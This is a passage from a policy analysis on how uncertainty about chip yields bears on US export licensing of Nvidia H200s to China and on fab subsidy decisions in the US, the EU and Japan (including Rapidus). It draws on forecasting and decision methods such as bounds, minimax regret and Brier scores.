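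The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect that same day. Officials stopped presuming they would refuse H200 licences and began reviewing applications case by case. An exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and an independent US laboratory has to test samples from each shipment. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

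None of these conditions depends on Chinese production, and the rule's preamble contains no estimate of it. Yield uncertainty can therefore affect whether Washington should have such a rule, but it does not directly affect whether an application meets the conditions.

### What happened to the sales

*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (Institute for Progress, 2026) estimated that the 50% limit would allow exports of 787,000 to one million H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million by January. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock and made roughly 250,000 more before pausing production in early March to wait for Beijing's approval.

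Washington approved far more chips than China received. From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences, as FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports. (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a research institute, and its analyst opposes the sales.)

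Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* later reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong. By November about 600,000 were in storage there because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

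Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of $27,000 per H200, that is at most about 89,000 chips. Nvidia then stopped shipping and did not explain why. Congress may soon bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, but *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington still allows H200 sales case by case.

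The largest uncertainty in the December decision was Beijing's response. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, about a fifth of what the American rule could allow. That fivefold difference is twice the 2.5-fold difference between a 20% and a 50% yield. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was "rejecting our chips."

Chinese prices for Nvidia servers are also evidence against the "few million" estimate. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than six million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers would have less reason to pay that much if Huawei could supply millions of good substitutes. But some of the higher price may reflect a preference for Nvidia's software, so we can't use prices to establish how many Ascend chips Huawei made.

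### Chairman Moolenaar's threshold and cap

Moolenaar had proposed a different policy four months before the H200 decision, in a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). He wrote that American companies should sell China only chips that are at most marginally better than the best it can make at home "at a commercially relevant scale". He called this limit a rolling technical threshold because it would rise as Chinese chips improved. Officials would set it using four measures that the Commerce Department already uses: processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth.

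He also proposed capping China's total computing power at 10% of America's. Both limits would depend on the quality and number of China's chips, which the intelligence agencies would assess each year with medium or high confidence.

Yield uncertainty has little effect on the cap. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 computing output below 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the edge of its confidence intervals. Logic yield matters most for the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which don't need high-bandwidth memory. Even if poor yields halved their number, Huawei's output would fall only from 3.8% to 3.0% of Nvidia's.

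Imports change the total much more. The H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so each H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent. The table uses Nvidia's output, 23 million H100-equivalents, as a stand-in for America's total.

| What counts towards China's total in 2026 | H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with half as many 950PRs | 0.69 million | 3.0% |
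| Huawei, Epoch AI's central estimate | 0.88 million | 3.8% |
| Huawei, plus the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong | 1.48 million | 6.4% |
| Huawei, plus one million H200s | 1.88 million | 8.2% |
| Huawei, other Chinese designers and one million H200s | 2.76 million | 12% |
| Three million 910Cs and nothing else | 2.4 million | 10.4% |

The fifth row assumes that the other Chinese designers together match Huawei's computing power. They shipped about as many chips as Huawei in 2025, so an agency that studied only SMIC and Huawei could miss a large part of the total. Their output is also at least as uncertain as Huawei's.

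Moolenaar also warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 cards. If each provided a fifth of an H100's computing power, together they would add as much as all the H200s in Hong Kong.

The choice of denominator can also determine the answer. About 75% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. If officials counted only that share of Nvidia's 2026 output, the cap would be about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's output plus one million H200s would exceed it. Adding the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design would raise the cap.

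Moolenaar's letter also does not make clear whether the cap covers each year's new chips or all the chips a country has accumulated. If it covers the accumulated total, China would exceed it by holding more than 7.5% of the world's AI computing power. Officials would also have to decide whether to count chips in a Hong Kong warehouse. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Chinese companies aren't using those chips yet.

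A limit on computing power is easier to apply to a single data centre, because the operator can count its own chips and nobody has to estimate a foreign factory's yield. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to American chips, which Chinese companies can rent in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That is about 760 H200s.

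### A threshold that yield can flip

The rolling threshold is much more sensitive to yield because a chip either reaches "commercially relevant scale" or doesn't. Moolenaar gave no number for that scale. If SMIC allocated 5,200 wafers a month to the 910C, those wafers would hold about five million dies a year. With an 80% packaging yield, that would be enough for 400,000 finished accelerators if the die yield were 20%, and one million if it were 50%.

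| "Commercially relevant scale" | Die yield needed | Result for yields of 20–50% |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 a year | 10% | Always met |
| 500,000 a year | 25% | Depends on yield |
| 800,000 a year | 40% | Depends on yield |
| 1.2 million a year | 60% | Never met |

If the 910C qualifies, it sets the baseline at about 0.8 H100-equivalents. The H200 is 25% faster than that, which officials might accept as a marginal improvement. If the 910C doesn't qualify, the baseline could fall to the Ascend 950, which has half the H100's arithmetic speed. The H200 would then be twice as fast as the baseline, which no one could reasonably call marginal. With the scale set at 500,000, the legality of H200 sales could depend on whether SMIC's yield is 24% or 26%.

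The earlier yield range implies about an 80% chance that the true yield is above 25% and about a 20% chance that it is above 40%. The 910C would therefore probably pass a 500,000-chip test and probably fail an 800,000-chip one. Congress could avoid such arguments by raising the permitted performance gradually as Chinese output grows, or by choosing a scale well outside the plausible range.

The definition of "domestically" matters just as much. The table counts 910Cs with Chinese logic dies, wherever their memory comes from. If the memory also had to be Chinese, the two million memory stacks that SemiAnalysis forecasts would be enough for only about 200,000 finished 910Cs. Production would then fall short of the 500,000-chip test at every yield in the range.

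An overestimate of Chinese output affects Moolenaar's two limits in opposite ways. It can make a better Chinese chip appear to have reached commercial scale, which raises the technical threshold and allows the sale of better American chips. But it also leaves less room for American chips under the 10% cap. If officials took "a few million" to mean three million 910Cs, Huawei alone would exceed the cap and no American chips could be sold, although the same estimate was reportedly a reason to sell them in December 2025.

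Moolenaar also didn't specify what would happen if a yearly assessment failed to meet the confidence requirement. An assessment based on the current open evidence about SMIC would deserve low confidence. Officials might then keep the previous year's limits, or assume the lowest or highest plausible output. Agencies might also label the assessment "moderate", as they seem to do with most of their work. If the law specified a fallback, analysts would have less reason to inflate their confidence.

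### Ranges in place of false precision

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact policy predictions that the evidence can't support. In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), he cites the Congressional Budget Office's 2010 estimate that the new health-care law would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. The headline estimate had no range, although it depended on how millions of people and companies would respond to a complicated law.

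Manski also described "dueling certitudes", in which experts reach contradictory exact answers by making different assumptions. One of his examples is a pair of American studies from the 1990s that disagreed about whether drug treatment or attacks on the cocaine supply gave better value for money. The US figures of 200,000 Ascend chips and "a few million" have the same problem, even though both came from one administration.

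His remedy is to start with assumptions that almost everyone would accept, calculate the bounds they imply, and then show how each stronger assumption narrows them. The table applies this method to Huawei's 910C output in 2026, based on the assumptions that SMIC gives the chip 20,000 wafers a month, the top of SemiAnalysis's baseline, and that 80% of packages work.

| Assumptions | 910Cs in 2026 |
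|---|---|
| 20,000 wafers a month, any yield | 0–7.7 million |
| Add a die yield of 20–50% | 1.5–3.8 million |
| Add a limit on memory | About 0.4–0.6 million |

The last range runs from Epoch AI's estimate of 430,000 to Huawei's reported plan for 600,000. Even the bottom of the yield-based range is far above this range, so the yield assumption gives a misleading answer unless the memory limit is also applied. A reader who thinks Huawei has found a large new source of memory can use the second row instead.

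Conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Officials often dislike wide ranges because they have to choose one policy, but they can choose one without pretending to know the true number.

### Choosing when output is uncertain

One method is to compare the regret from each choice, which is how much worse its result is than that of the best choice in hindsight. Suppose officials can license all the H200s that China wants, a third of them, or none. The regret scores are invented, based on the assumption that licensing too many chips is twice as harmful as licensing too few.

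| Choice | Huawei can make few accelerators | Huawei can make many | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| License none | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| License one third | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| License all | 40 | 0 | 40 |

If officials overestimate Huawei's output and license all chip exports, China gets computing power it couldn't have produced. If they underestimate it and license none, Nvidia loses sales and Huawei gains customers. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI companies working on Huawei's Ascend chips could also expose software faults and help Huawei fix them.

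Officials who can't justify any probability for Huawei's output might choose the option whose largest possible regret is lowest, a rule known as minimax regret. Manski has defended it as a reasonable choice under deep uncertainty. With these scores, officials using the rule would license a third of the chips. This assumes that regret changes in proportion to the number of chips, which might not be true if, for example, the first 100,000 H200s were enough for China to train a leading model.

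Officials who do have a probability can compare the average regrets. Let $p$ be the chance that Huawei can make many accelerators, $R_o$ the regret from overestimating it and $R_u$ the regret from underestimating it. Licensing everything is better than licensing nothing if:

$$p > \frac{R_o}{R_o + R_u}$$

With scores of 40 and 20, $p$ has to be above 67% to justify the sales. An 80% chance that Huawei can reach the relevant scale would be enough, but a 20% chance would not. If officials thought overestimating Huawei was nine times as harmful as underestimating it, they would need to be 90% sure, and even an 80% chance would be too low.

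Most of the disagreement between Moolenaar and the administration is probably about these scores. A better yield estimate can change $p$, but it can't settle how much harm would result from China having another million H200s.

Published estimates of that harm also vary. IFP calculated in March 2026 that a million chips would give China about four times the computing power it could make domestically that year. A million H200s would provide only about 1.1 times the computing power in Epoch AI's September estimate for Huawei. Epoch AI's total is higher than IFP's partly because it includes Ascend chips with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.

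Making new H200s for China also does harm that doesn't depend on Huawei. IFP estimates that producing 100,000 of them could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's more powerful B200s, because both chips use the same kind of memory. For each H200 exported, the United States would give up about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. If this loss added ten points to the harm from licensing everything, the scores would become 50 and 10, and $p$ would have to exceed 83%. The loss applies mainly to new production. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling existing stock at current prices would deprive American customers of chips.

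Beijing's import limits make both errors smaller. If China admits only a fifth of the licensed chips, the sales add less to its computing power but also take fewer customers from Huawei.

### How to word the estimate

Kessler's "at or below 200,000" was an upper bound, which is better than an exact figure, but he did not say how likely it was to hold or what it covered. In his August letter, Moolenaar wrote that Lutnick had projected that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture" up to 200,000, which supports the view that Kessler's figure covered only Chinese production.

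Moolenaar then compared the 200,000 with the about 14 million AI chips that American companies were deploying in 2025, which puts Huawei's total at 1.4% of the American one. The 812,000 accelerators that Huawei shipped would be 5.8%. Most of the American companies' chips also came from factories abroad, so an explicit definition of which chips to count might have prevented the mismatch.

A fuller statement for 2026 might read as follows, with a range chosen for illustration around Epoch AI's 1.5 million:

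> Huawei will likely finish between 1.0 and 2.0 million Ascend accelerators in 2026. This range counts packaged accelerators, including those with foreign dies or memory. It assumes that Huawei gets enough slower memory for 750,000 Ascend 950PRs. If it gets only half that, both ends of the range fall by about 0.4 million. SMIC's die yield matters little if SMIC can allocate at least 7,000 wafers a month to the Ascend 950. Confidence in this judgement is low because the memory supply figures come mainly from one research firm and from reports of Huawei's plans. On 30 June 2027 the department will compare the range with market data on Huawei's 2026 shipments.

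The statement gives Congress a usable number and identifies the assumption most likely to be wrong. It keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires. A classified version could add the sources and the yield range.

The scoring date matters because officials otherwise have little reason to revisit a bad forecast. Yes-or-no forecasts are commonly measured by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). A perfect score is 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. If Kessler had given a 90% chance that Huawei's total would be at or below 200,000, he would have scored 0.81 based on IDC's later count of 812,000. Nobody can score his actual figure fairly because it came without a probability or a definition.

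A judgement that Huawei is "capable of producing a few million" chips is even harder to score, because Huawei could have chosen to produce fewer than it was able to. Officials can pair such a judgement with a testable one, such as a 20% chance that Huawei will ship more than two million Ascend chips in 2026. One result proves little about the forecaster, but after ten or twenty, Congress could see whether the department usually overestimates or underestimates China.

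### What the law requires

American law doesn't require the Commerce Department to publish an analysis like this. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency normally has to propose a rule, invite public comments and respond to the important ones before the rule takes effect, but the act exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States".

The department has a broader exemption for export controls. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 frees it from notice-and-comment requirements, and the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on that section to put the H200 rule into effect immediately. The section also excludes these rules from the usual provisions for judicial review, so a company can't easily challenge one in court on the grounds that officials ignored uncertainty. The government must still notify two congressional committees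 of changes in advance and explain the reasons, but Moolenaar's select committee isn't one of them.

The White House also requires agencies, under Executive Order 12866, to assess the costs and benefits of significant rules and submit the rules for review. The order's foreign-affairs exemption doesn't cover rules on exporting non-defence goods, and the bureau classed the H200 rule as significant. White House guidance in Circular A-4 calls for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's economic effects reach $1 billion a year. Nvidia's licensed sales to China passed that amount in a single quarter, although sales aren't the same as economic effects.

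Executive Order 12866 gives outsiders no right to sue over an agency's poor analysis. The department may have done a classified analysis, but the H200 rule's preamble contains no cost-benefit estimate and no discussion of uncertainty about Chinese output. It does include a forecast of 100 more licence applications a year, taking an extra 28.3 hours. The bureau didn't analyse the effects on small businesses because that duty applies only when an agency has to seek public comments.

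The department can still choose to ask for comments. It put the November 2026 remote-access rule into effect immediately but is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and many are likely to concern the 12-million threshold. It could also publish a range for Chinese output and let chip companies and researchers challenge the assumptions behind it.

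## Using the estimate in a subsidy decision

A government that funds a fab at home can ask the company for its yield data, so secrecy matters much less than it does with SMIC. But before the fab is built, the company can only forecast yield, and its engineers may be nearly as unsure of the forecast as the officials are. The company also has a reason to skew the forecast, because it affects how much public money the company gets.

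### What a slow start costs

Suppose a wafer costs $20,000 to make, including its share of the building and tools, and holds 80 large dies. Each candidate die then costs $250, but the good dies have to pay for the bad ones:

$$\text{cost per good die} = \frac{\text{cost per wafer}}{N \times Y_{\text{die}}}$$

| Die yield | Good dies per wafer | Cost per good die |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 | $625 |
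| 60% | 48 | $417 |
| 80% | 64 | $313 |

Raising the yield from 40% to 60% saves twice as much per die as raising it from 60% to 80%.

If buyers pay $400 for a good die, the fab loses a lot of money at a 40% yield, loses a little at 60% and makes a profit at 80%. The next table shows a fab that starts 10,000 wafers a month for four years. It plans to average a 40% yield in the first year, 60% in the second and 80% after that.

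| Average yield in years 1 to 4 | Good dies | Profit or loss over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 60%, 80%, 80% (the plan) | 25.0 million | $384 million profit |
| 40%, 60%, 60%, 80% | 23.0 million | $384 million loss |
| 40%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 21.1 million | $1.15 billion loss |

The fab starts 480,000 wafers in all three cases, but in the lower two rows it reaches 80% yield a year late. If yield is stuck at 60% in the third year, output that year falls by a quarter and total output over the four years falls by 8%. To break even, the fab needs no subsidy on the original plan, $384 million in the second case and $1.15 billion in the third.

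Many contract chipmakers charge by the wafer, so the customer pays for the bad dies. But low yields soon reduce what the fab can charge. A customer who values a good die at $400 would pay only $12,800 for a wafer at a 40% yield, compared with $25,600 at 80%.

Officials can check whether a forecast like this is realistic. Under the exponential formula, the defect density for a 665 mm² die has to fall from 0.138 to 0.034 per cm² for the yield to rise from 40% to 80%. That requires a fall of 5.7% a month over the planned two years, or 3.8% a month over three. The average rates in Leachman's survey of older processes were 4.0–6.5% a month, so a reviewer could reasonably believe either schedule, although the choice between them changes the fab's finances by at least $768 million. An applicant who promised an 80% yield in one year would need a fall of 11% a month, close to the fastest rate for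 any product in the survey.

Officials should also question the 80% yield itself. TSMC's reported defect density of 0.09 per square centimetre on its 7 nm process would give a yield of only 55% on a die this large. An applicant forecasting 80% is probably counting dies with a few sections switched off, and officials should ask what those dies sell for.

### What the United States asked applicants to forecast

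The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build or expand fabs and their suppliers' plants in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, ran the programme. NIST's funding notice, *CHIPS Incentives Program*, set the rules for fabs and a June 2024 deadline for full applications.

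Applicants had to break down their revenue forecasts by capacity, utilisation, "assumed yield" and price, and justify each assumption. NIST built the same structure into a template for smaller suppliers:

$$\text{revenue} = \text{capacity} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{yield} \times \text{average price}$$

This is close to the production formula for accelerators, but it includes a price. It also distinguishes a fab that sells few chips because its machines are idle from one that sells few because its chips don't work, which a sales figure alone can't do.

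NIST's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) recommended a spreadsheet with live formulas, so that a reviewer could change the yield and see the effect on cash flow. The forecasts had to run quarterly through the first year the project broke even on cash, then annually for the rest of the fab's useful life, which NIST put at 20 years or more. NIST's example fab had three processes, each with its own yield.

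That guidance refers to "wafer yields" without defining them. In NIST's example the fab sells wafers, so the term could mean the share of wafers that get through the factory intact, which is usually far higher than the share of dies that work. An applicant could honestly enter 95% for a process on which only 40% of large dies work. A reviewer who wants to know how many chips the country will get also has to ask for the die yield and die size.

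Applicants also had to show how the project would perform if things went better or worse than expected. The funding notice suggested testing a delay in yield, and the guidance suggested testing lower yields caused by operating problems. Applicants could choose how large a setback to test, as long as they explained the choice. In the worked example, the fab still breaks even over four years if its yield levels off at 75% instead of 80%. An applicant could present that result as proof of resilience and never mention that a one-year delay would make the project lose money.

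An investment committee assessed each application against six criteria, and senior Commerce officials had to approve any award. For applications that reached due diligence, the department hired outside advisers at the applicant's expense. Yield mattered most for two of the criteria, financial strength and technical feasibility. Reviewers considered how the project would cope with "reduced project performance" and whether it could reach full production in a reasonable time. A company's last three production ramps are probably better evidence than its forecast for the next one, and applicants had to describe comparable fabs they had opened in the previous ten years, including their output and cost. The notice doesn't explicitly require those fabs' yields, but officials could ask for more information at any point.

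Under these rules, applicants had reasons to forecast yields that were too low as well as too high, although the usual worry is optimism. A high forecast makes a project look viable, but it also makes the subsidy look unnecessary, and applicants had to show that they wouldn't invest without it. In the worked example, an applicant who forecasts the original plan has no four-year shortfall to cover, while one who forecasts a year's delay can ask for hundreds of millions of dollars. A large chipmaker that will probably build anyway may therefore gain from forecasting a slow ramp. A new company that has to convince officials it can make chips at all is more likely to overstate its yield.

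NIST expected most grants to cover 5–15% of a project's capital cost, in addition to a tax credit. If the fab in the example cost $10 billion to build, the grant would be $0.5–1.5 billion. The $768 million at stake in the milder delay is within that range, so a one-year error in the yield forecast could involve as much money as the whole grant.

### What the milestones measure

NIST paid grants in stages as projects reached milestones. The department negotiated these milestones for each project rather than setting them in the notice. Some covered capital spending, and others covered training or operating costs. The department generally expected to pay out at the same rate as the company spent private money.

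None of the milestones in the notice is based on the number of good chips produced. A signed award could include one that is, since the department was free to negotiate the terms. But payments that track spending will mostly go out while the company builds the fab and buys tools, before anyone knows the yield. The fab in the example would receive the same money on the same dates even if its yield got stuck at 40%.

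A government can pay a subsidy as the company builds the fab and installs the tools. Officials can check progress by visiting the building and counting the tools, and the company gets the money while it is paying for them. But if yield is low, the finished fab may produce far fewer working chips than the government expected.

### National targets and what they count

In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set a goal for the United States to make about 20% of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030. People often treat such a goal as a share of wafer capacity, because capacity is easier to measure. A country's share of chips equals its share of wafer capacity only if all fabs have the same yield and make dies of the same size.

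If a country has a share $w$ of the world's wafers, and its yield is $r$ times the average yield elsewhere, its share of working dies is:

$$s = \frac{w\,r}{w\,r + 1 - w}$$

If a country processes 20% of the wafers at a 50% yield, and fabs abroad have an 80% yield, it makes only 13.5% of the working dies. It would need almost 29% of the wafers to make 20% of the working dies. New fabs tend to have the lowest yields, so a country that is expanding quickly will have a larger share of wafers than of working dies until its yields catch up.

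Die size can distort the comparison even more. A wafer holds about 80 dies of 665 mm² but roughly 460 phone processors of 137 mm². If a country with 20% of the world's wafers used them all for AI dies while every other country made phone chips, it would have only 4% of the world's working dies at equal yields, yet almost nobody would say it had failed. For AI policy, a target in working silicon area or H100-equivalents would make more sense than one in wafers or chips.

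The European Union also has a 20% target for 2030, but measures it by value. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) defines it as a fifth of world production of "cutting-edge and sustainable" microchips. The auditors found that the EU was very unlikely to meet the target. Even with a significant increase in manufacturing capacity, the European Commission forecast a share of 11.7% by 2030, up from 9.8% in 2022 according to EUbusiness.

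A value target accounts for yield, because a fab can't sell defective chips. It also depends on prices and on which chips a region makes, so a fab could meet all its production goals and still add little to Europe's share if its chips are cheap. Growth in other regions also affects that share. European capacity rose by 63% between 2012 and 2022, but Europe's share of world capacity fell because other regions built faster.

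The European Court of Auditors criticised the EU's chip law for its unclear targets and found that the Commission had incomplete information on what state-funded fabs contributed to them. The auditors' chart of regional shares counts capacity in 200 mm wafer equivalents and leaves out fabs that start fewer than 5,000 wafers a month. That is a sensible way to compare factories, but it does not measure progress towards a target for chip value. The Commission would need each funded fab's sales, and preferably its yield, to know whether a shortfall came from low-priced chips, idle production lines or defective chips.

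Japan has set a sales target instead of a share. It wants chips made in the country to bring in 15 trillion yen in 2030. That figure is easy to check against company accounts, but a jump in memory prices could help Japan reach it even if the country made no more working chips than before.

### How Japan judges Rapidus

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, aims to start mass-producing 2 nm chips in Hokkaido between October 2027 and March 2028. It has never run a commercial fab, so the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has no earlier ramp to compare its forecasts with.

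By April 2026 the Japanese government had committed up to 2.454 trillion yen to Rapidus, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* (2026). Of that, 2.354 trillion was for research and development and 100 billion was spent on shares. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) reports that the government bought another 150 billion yen of shares in June, which brings the total to about 2.6 trillion yen, or roughly $16 billion. METI expects the 2 nm project to cost more than 4 trillion yen and the next generations at least 3 trillion more, with much of the money coming from private investors and state-guaranteed loans.

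METI approves the research money one year at a time. The main tasks for each year appear in METI's *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業（AI 基盤モデル及び先端半導体関連技術開発事業）中間評価報告書* (2026), a mid-term evaluation of the fund that supports Rapidus.

| Fiscal year | Maximum research support | Main published tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70 billion yen | Choose a site, sign a partnership with IBM, order an EUV scanner |
| 2023 | 260 billion yen | Lay the foundations, send researchers to IBM |
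| 2024 | 590 billion yen | Begin installing tools |
| 2025 | 802.5 billion yen | Start the pilot line, develop an early design kit |
| 2026 | 631.5 billion yen | Release the full design kit, meet the year's defect-density target |

A design kit is the set of files customers need to design chips for a particular process. The first four years' tasks were mostly about sites, partners and equipment. The 2026 list includes a defect density target, the only public milestone that directly concerns yield. Defect density is a good measure because officials can convert it into a yield for any die size. But METI hasn't published the target figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it is ambitious.

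Rapidus's approved business plan also includes a yield condition, again without a figure. METI summarises it as raising transistor performance and yield, before mass production starts, to a level good enough to win customers on quality and cost. This is a reasonable commercial test, but one customer might accept a low yield in return for fast delivery or a discount, and the company could then argue that it had met the condition.

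METI's other indicators are even broader. For a tax break that Rapidus receives, METI describes better yield as a step towards mass production but measures success by whether research and construction follow the plan.

In July 2025 Rapidus confirmed that a prototype 2 nm transistor worked. That was an achievement for a pilot line only a few months old, but it is weak evidence about yield, because a large die contains billions of transistors.

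Outside experts reviewed Rapidus's progress in the spring of 2026, and METI then approved the 631.5 billion yen. METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026) reported that development was on schedule. Rapidus was talking to more than 60 potential customers and had reached rough price quotes with about ten. Its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, was more guarded, telling reporters that the company was still at the first of ten stages of the climb, according to METI's *第８回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026), a set of papers for the ministry's expert subcommittee.

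The same papers track competitors by wafer capacity. They report that Samsung's planned fab in Texas might start 50,000 wafers a month instead of 20,000, but they don't estimate how many of the chips would work. To judge whether the market will have room for Rapidus, METI also needs to estimate the yields of Rapidus's rivals, and it is as much an outsider to those companies as American analysts are to SMIC.

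### Should payment depend on yield?

The strongest argument for linking payment to yield is that a company knows more about its prospects than officials do, and its choice between contracts can reveal some of what it knows. A government could offer $900 million during construction, or $800 million plus a $150 million bonus if the fab reaches an 80% yield by its third year. Ignoring interest, the second offer is worth more to the company only if it thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of earning the bonus. If an applicant forecasts an 80% yield but picks the first offer, officials have good reason to doubt the forecast.

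The main benefits of the bonus are better information and some protection for taxpayers if the fab underperforms. It would do less to make engineers work harder. In the worked example, reaching 80% yield a year earlier is already worth at least $768 million in sales, so another $150 million adds at most a fifth to the reward.

One objection to publishing a company's yield is that rivals could use it to undercut the company and customers could use it to bargain down prices. Emiko Hamada, a member of the panel that evaluated METI's fund, asked the ministry to report what its outside experts had concluded about each project. METI refused because the assessments contained sensitive company information and the experts hadn't written them for publication. Interim milestones are also confidential.

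This is a good reason not to publish weekly yields, but a weak reason to keep every result secret. An independent engineer could inspect the test records and announce only whether the fab had passed. The government could also publish the target after a few years, when competitors would have little use for it.

A company could game a yield target by choosing what to make. Because small dies yield far better than large ones, a contract that simply required 80% yield would reward the fab for making phone chips, even if the government had paid for AI capacity. The company could also loosen its tests, count only its best batches or run an older process. To prevent this, the contract would have to specify the process, the die area, the test and a period over which every wafer counts. A defect-density target would account for differences in die size, though the company could still choose a layout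 that is easy to manufacture.

The timing of payments is harder to fix because a fab needs most of its money before it makes its first wafer. Rapidus will have received more than 2.6 trillion yen before mass production begins. If the company in the example borrowed at 10% and received the bonus three years after the rest of the grant, the bonus would be worth about $113 million at the start. The company would then have to be 89% sure of success to choose it, and many good projects are less certain than that. Holding back money also hurts a struggling fab when its losses are largest.

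The government then has to decide whether it would let the fab fail. METI has told its evaluators that poor progress can lead to a revised plan or cancellation. But the industry minister has called Rapidus a national project that must succeed, and a company that believes him has less reason to fear missing a target.

Japan's shareholding in Rapidus links part of the public money to yield without a published target, because the shares will be worth more if the company can make good chips cheaply. After its first investment, the state held 11.5% of the votes and a "golden share" that lets it veto important decisions. It can convert its non-voting shares and take much greater control if Rapidus is heading for insolvency, commits fraud or gives the government false reports, and talks fail to fix the problem. Low yield alone is not one of these conditions, but lying to METI about yield could meet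 them.
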